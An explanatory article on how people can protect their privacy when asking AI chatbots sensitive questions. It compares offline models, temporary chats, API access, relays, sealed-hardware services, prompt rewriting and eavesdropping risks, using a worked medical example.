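European regulators have disagreed about whether a model itself counts as personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, because the weights hold statistical relationships between fragments of words rather than records about people. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. In guidance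 published in 2025, France's regulator said it expects developers to assess their models, often by trying to extract data from them.

This dispute mostly concerns the companies that train and distribute models. EU data protection law does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so someone who runs a model at home for private use probably does not need the dispute settled. A clinic or employer that uses a model to make decisions about people has more reason to ask what tests the developer has done.

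A model's statements about a private person may also be false. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The reply also correctly named his home town. An offline model can make the same kind of mistake, and the user has no search tool to check it with.

### What an offline model costs

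The main drawback of running a model offline is weaker answers. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the real gap might be longer.

Larger open models are closer to the leading services, but most are far too large for home computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months that year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores on a combined benchmark in June. GLM-5.2, the best open model, scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

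In *The Desktop Frontier*, an engineering conference talk, Osman (2026) forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, around the end of 2027. By then, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched would be about 21 months old, which suggests a longer delay than Epoch AI's estimate. Someone with an expensive gaming card should therefore probably expect answers like those the leading services gave six months to two years ago. A laptop that can run only a 9-billion-parameter model will be further behind.

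A small model can often rewrite a letter, summarise a document or explain a common illness well enough. It is likely to fall further behind larger models on difficult legal or medical reasoning and on questions about obscure facts, which a smaller file has less room to store.

An offline model also has no information from after its training. It can't report this week's train times, a recent change in the law or a new drug recall, and it may give an outdated answer without warning. Downloading a newer model every few months helps with general knowledge but not with daily events. Some people use a program such as Kiwix to keep an offline copy of Wikipedia, so they can check answers without going online.

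Someone who already has a suitable computer can run a model offline for almost nothing, but $2,500 for a new graphics card would pay for more than ten years of an ad-free ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month. The user also has to spend time on setup and take responsibility for backups, updates and deleting old files, which a chat service would handle.

A person who doubts an offline model's answer may check it with a search engine, which can undo much of the privacy benefit. Suppose a woman asks an offline model whether she can take ibuprofen with lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder. If she then types the same question into Google, Google gets the information she kept from the chatbot companies, and the sites she clicks on may contain trackers.

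*As We May Search* (2026) recommends avoiding outside searches where possible and otherwise sending only what the lookup needs. She could search for a general list of ibuprofen's interactions, which many people read, and find lithium on it herself. Google would then receive the name of a common painkiller but not the medicine that points to her diagnosis.

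## Options between an offline model and an ad-funded service

Some questions need a stronger model than a home computer can run. Several options give access to such a model while exposing less personal information than an ordinary free chat, and people can combine some of them.

Suppose a 52-year-old man has been thirsty for weeks and gets up three times a night to urinate. He wants to ask a chatbot whether he has diabetes or whether one of his medications could be the cause, and his question mentions his weight and his father's heart attack. He plans to buy a blood glucose meter from an online pharmacy afterwards. A small offline model would probably suggest diabetes, but a larger model is more likely to be right about whether a medication is causing his symptoms.

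The table compares what happens to his question. The last column matters because a company can drop a promise, a customer can enforce a contract, and outsiders can check some technical designs.

| Option | Who can read the question | What remains afterwards | Ads | What he relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | OpenAI | A copy for up to 30 days | None in that chat | A promise |
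| ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI | The chat, until he deletes it | None | A promise |
| OpenAI's API on standard terms | OpenAI | A copy for 30 days, and a log on his computer | None | A contract |
| An app with a zero-retention agreement | The app's company and the model's provider | Whatever the app's company keeps | Up to the app | A contract between two companies, and the app's promise |
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo and the model's provider | A copy at the provider for up to 30 days | Possible in principle | A promise, backed by contracts |
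| Sealed hardware | Only the software on the sealed server | Nothing, if the software works as described | Only if that software includes them | A design that outsiders can partly check |

### Temporary chats and paid plans

A temporary chat is the easiest option because it combines several settings. Private modes usually keep old memories out of the chat, save no new ones and exclude the chat from training (Jazlan et al.). With no memory saved, the man's symptoms won't appear in a cover letter months later.

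OpenAI still receives every word of a temporary chat, along with the user's account details. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for a shorter time, up to 72 hours under the rules it announced in 2025. A court order can override either company's limit, as the New York Times case showed. A user who asks about a blood test also can't return to the chat when the results arrive, so he needs to save the answer on his own computer.

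OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans remove ads but leave data storage unchanged, and subscribing gives the company the user's billing details. Temporary chats on the Free plan also have no ads, so someone who asks every sensitive question in one doesn't need to pay to keep ads away from those questions.

### API access with little or no storage

The man could open a developer account and connect it to a chat program on his own computer. The provider would receive his question but wouldn't train on it by default, and his chat history would stay in the program.

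Paying per token can cost less than a subscription. In 2025, a strong model typically cost about $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. At WildChat's average message lengths, a ten-turn conversation would cost about 17 cents, so $20 would pay for roughly 115 of them.

If he used an app whose developer has a zero-retention agreement, his question would stay out of the provider's logs, so an order like the one in the New York Times case would not cover it. But he has no contract with the model's provider, and the app's developer may keep its own log. The agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its automatic safety checks.

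Services such as OpenRouter sell access to many companies' models through one account. Jazlan and colleagues describe how OpenRouter forwards prompts either directly to a model's developer or through its own infrastructure. This adds another company that handles the prompt. Hosts also have different storage terms, so a user would need to check those of each host they allow.

### Relays that hide the user's address

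Duck.ai, run by DuckDuckGo, removes the user's IP address before passing questions to models from several companies. The model's provider receives each question from DuckDuckGo's servers, without an account name and mixed with other people's questions. DuckDuckGo says its agreements forbid providers to train on the chats and require them to delete the text within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Duck.ai keeps recent chats on the user's device.

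A relay can't hide what the text itself reveals. If the man pastes in a letter from his doctor, the provider learns his name from the letter. A VPN also hides his IP address but has the same limit, and it protects him even less if he logs in with his usual account.

DuckDuckGo itself receives both the user's address and question. A stricter design, Oblivious HTTP, splits this information between two companies. The user's device encrypts the question, so the first company sees the address but can't read the question. The first company forwards the question to the second, which can read it but never sees the address. This works as long as the two companies don't compare records.

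### How sealed hardware works

A model can't process text under ordinary encryption, so its server has to hold the question in readable form. Confidential computing uses sealed hardware to restrict who else can read it there. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025, and Meta uses a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

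The details vary between systems. The steps below combine the general account in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) with Apple's account in *Private Cloud Compute*.

1. The server's chip contains a secret from the factory, from which it derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the protected software runs, the chip encrypts everything that software holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the software stops.
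2. As the server loads each layer of software, the chip calculates a hash of it, known as a measurement, and signs the result. If someone added a line of code that copied questions to a file, the measurement would change.
3. Before sending anything, the man's phone checks the signature and compares the measurements with a public log of approved software.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts his question with a new key, then locks that key so that only the servers it has checked can open it. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
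5. A server opens the key, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. In Apple's design it then deletes the question. It also changes the encryption key for its disk at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple also left out the usual remote login tools and general-purpose logging. Apple points out that staff fixing a fault on an ordinary service might accidentally record thousands of requests. Requests reach Apple through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address. The phone encrypts each request for only some of the servers, so an attacker who broke into one server could read only a small share of the traffic.

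Sealed hardware doesn't rule out advertising. A company could run ad-matching software inside the sealed server, and a user who asked about blood sugar might then see an ad for a glucose meter even though no employee had read the question. If the company publishes its software, researchers could at least discover the ad matching.

The protection also covers only the features that use it. Google's system handles certain features on Pixel phones, but ordinary Gemini chats follow Google's normal storage rules.

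### What outsiders have found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones. They confirmed that the devices use the system Apple describes and found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. The Mac sent text to the cloud for summaries and tables but proofread it locally. It didn't tell users whether it was using the cloud, and no setting restricted it to local models.

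They also found flaws in the digital passes that let a phone use the service anonymously. They could use a supposedly single-use pass between two and five times. Each pass also contains a value that could link requests from the same device, though only the server handling the request receives everything needed to link them. The live service skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. None of these flaws exposed anyone's text, but they weaken the separation between people and their requests.

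In their tests, which ended in March 2026, Apple's model also scored roughly 17 to 23 points below Gemini 3 Pro on a general knowledge benchmark. On a harder benchmark, it tended to give several answers to multiple-choice questions about biology and health, which suggests it may handle the man's question poorly. Apple has since introduced models built with Google's technology, and these may do better.

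A signed measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with their own small imitation of Apple's checks. They ran two photo-processing programs on 27 pictures. Both passed the checks and returned identical images, but one secretly kept a gradient, a set of corrections for training a model. They rebuilt a shrunken copy of the picture almost perfectly from this 48-kilobyte record, which is far larger than a typed question.

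The experiment means that somebody has to study the approved software, though it is no evidence that Apple does anything similar. Apple makes studying it harder than it could be. Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't rebuild the running programs from source code, so they have to analyse the finished programs.

Two security companies have audited rival systems. Google hired one of them, NCC Group, in spring 2025 to review the overall design of Private AI Compute and then selected parts of it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). NCC Group warns that an attacker could use the timing of requests to unmask users. Google called this risk theoretical and said it was fixing two other flaws that could have let attackers overload the service. NCC Group concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google as a whole unavoidably keeps the power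 to bypass those protections. Google's *Private AI Compute Technical Brief* links to open-source code for some related components, which outsiders can inspect.

Trail of Bits listed 28 findings, several of them serious, in its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing. For example, the system didn't verify that its graphics chips were genuine, so a tampered chip might have received readable text. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the software images, the same obstacle Dittmar and colleagues found at Apple.

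Physical attacks can defeat these chips. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. Recent Intel and AMD server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered secret keys, including keys that sign measurements. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. The attack requires control of the server and physical access to it, so a dishonest data centre is a greater worry than a remote hacker.

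Apple's design for other companies' data centres includes defences that should make forged measurements less useful. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud in June 2026, with protections arriving in stages over the summer. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the system. For the parts that could leak user data, it requires evidence from the chips of at least two independent companies. The drawback, Husain and Nguyen point out, is that users now have to trust the hardware and software of more companies.

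A few independent services offer a general chatbot on sealed hardware. Edgeless Systems' *Apple Private Cloud Compute* promotes the company's own service, Privatemode, which uses NVIDIA chips and offers an app and an API. Confer, from the creator of the Signal messenger, takes a similar approach. Smaller services like these generally run downloadable models, so their answers should be better than a home computer's but worse than a leading chatbot's.

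### Rewriting a question before sending it

People can also change a question before it leaves their computer, but removing names doesn't hide what the rest of the text implies. The man's question contains no name, and his symptoms would point to diabetes even if he deleted that word.

PromptPET, which Yang, Iqbal and colleagues released in July 2026, is designed to disguise details in a user's prompts that could be used for ad targeting. A local model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, identifies details that match any of 656 advertising-industry audience types. It also estimates how much the answer depends on each detail, then removes the detail, makes it vaguer, replaces it or adds a decoy question. The model needs a graphics card with about 12 GB of memory.

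The test used 2,182 real prompts from WildChat, with GPT-4.1 playing a provider that profiles its users. The privacy score compares the profiles GPT-4.1 built from the original and rewritten prompts, and a score of 1 means the original profile no longer shows. The answer score measures how much of the original answer is kept. The table shows each method applied to the man's question.

| Method | What the provider might receive | Privacy | Answer |
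|---|---|---|---|
| No change | "I'm 52 and always thirsty. Is it diabetes?" | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Remove | "I'm [removed] and always thirsty. Is it [removed]?" | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Make vaguer | "I'm middle-aged with a symptom. Is it a health condition?" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replace | "I'm 47 and always tired. Is it anaemia?" | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Add a decoy | The real question, plus one about a sore knee | 0.77 | 0.76 |
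| PromptPET's mixture | Usually a decoy | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Unchanged prompts score only 0.90 for answers because a model words its answer differently each time. PromptPET's answers score about a sixth lower than that. At this setting, which disguises every detail the software detects, the mixture used decoys for 85 per cent of details and did no better overall than decoys alone. Making details vaguer works slightly better when the user wants only light protection.

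With PromptPET, the provider could still recover much of the profile from 17.5 per cent of the prompts, usually from surrounding details that the software hadn't disguised. For 7.6 per cent of the prompts, the answer lost most of its usefulness. The software also added about 12 seconds to a typical request.

A more basic weakness of decoys is that they leave the real question in the message word for word. They can confuse an advertising profile, but they don't help if a hacker, court or human reviewer reads the log. The tests also covered only opening messages and a provider that did not try to filter out the decoys. Over several months, the man's real concern would keep returning while the decoys changed, and a provider could use that pattern to tell them apart.

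He can do some of this by hand. He can ask which common medicines cause thirst and frequent urination, then look for his own tablets in the answer. The provider doesn't learn his age or family history, but he gets no advice about his particular combination of tablets.

### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted chats

A user's internet provider and the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can't read an encrypted chat, but they can still see the size and timing of each packet. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount, so when a service sends an answer a few tokens at a time, the packet sizes vary with the lengths of the words.

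McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained software to pick out chats about money laundering from packet sizes and timing alone. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. On a scale where 100 per cent means finding every money-laundering chat with no false alarms, the software scored above 98 per cent for 17 of the models. It scored 82 to 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models, perhaps partly because Google sends many words at a time.

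McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one chat in about 10,000 concerned the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that the software could find 5 to 20 per cent of those chats without a false alarm. Their data can't fully support that projection, and they advise caution themselves. Even if the software had made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 chats and find the one real target at most a fifth of the time, so at most about 7 per cent of the flagged chats would concern the target subject.

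OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft and OpenAI add random filler to each piece of the answer. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining risk was probably not a practical one with the methods known at the time. Sending five tokens at a time worked well for most models, but it lowered the score against GPT-4o mini only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent.

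Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported more worrying results in *NetEcho*. Of the seven common ways of building a chat app they studied, only one had full defences. Despite the defences in place, their attack recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in medical and legal conversations. The attacker first has to collect many example conversations by using the same app, so the attack is more realistic against a specialised health app than against a general chatbot. The findings are also a reason for caution with small apps built on a large company's API, because their developers may not have added padding.

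More recent work supports only part of this concern. *SkillWatermark* (2026) notes that padding and sending tokens in batches have defeated the 2024 attack that reconstructed answers from word lengths, and that attacks which guess the subject depend on having seen the same prompt in training. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten models was answering. They identified with 76.7 per cent accuracy which of six kinds of task the user had set, compared with about 17 per cent by guessing. But they ran the models on their own server and repeated the same 60 prompts, and the categories were tasks such as coding and summarising. An eavesdropper would find it harder to spot an unfamiliar question about diabetes.

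Sealed hardware doesn't prevent these attacks, because the answer still crosses the network in pieces. A VPN hides the traffic from the café but lets the VPN company watch it instead. API users can often turn streaming off, so the whole answer arrives at once and an eavesdropper learns little more than its length and how long it took.

### The glucose meter

None of these options keeps the purchase private. The pharmacy learns the man's name, his address and that he bought a glucose meter, which reveals much of what he tried to keep private in the chat. If the pharmacy's site contains a tracker from Meta or OpenAI, that company may also learn of the purchase and receive his hashed email address, whichever chatbot he used.

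| How he asked | What could connect the question with the purchase |
|---|---|
| Temporary chat | The email address on his ChatGPT account, while OpenAI still has its copy |
| Paid plan | The same email address, for as long as the chat exists |
| API | The email address on his developer account, if he also gave it to the pharmacy |
| Duck.ai | No account, but a link he clicks in the answer may show the pharmacy where he came from |
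| Sealed hardware | Nothing on the server, though a link can reveal the same thing |
| Decoy question | The purchase itself, which shows that diabetes was the real worry and the sore knee was not |

The table shows what the companies could do, but there is no evidence that OpenAI matches temporary chats with purchases. The man can make a match harder by typing the pharmacy's address himself, using a browser that blocks trackers and giving the pharmacy an email address he uses nowhere else. Blocking trackers doesn't stop reports that the pharmacy sends from its own servers, and these might include his phone number. If he pays cash in a shop without showing a loyalty card, there is no online order to match.
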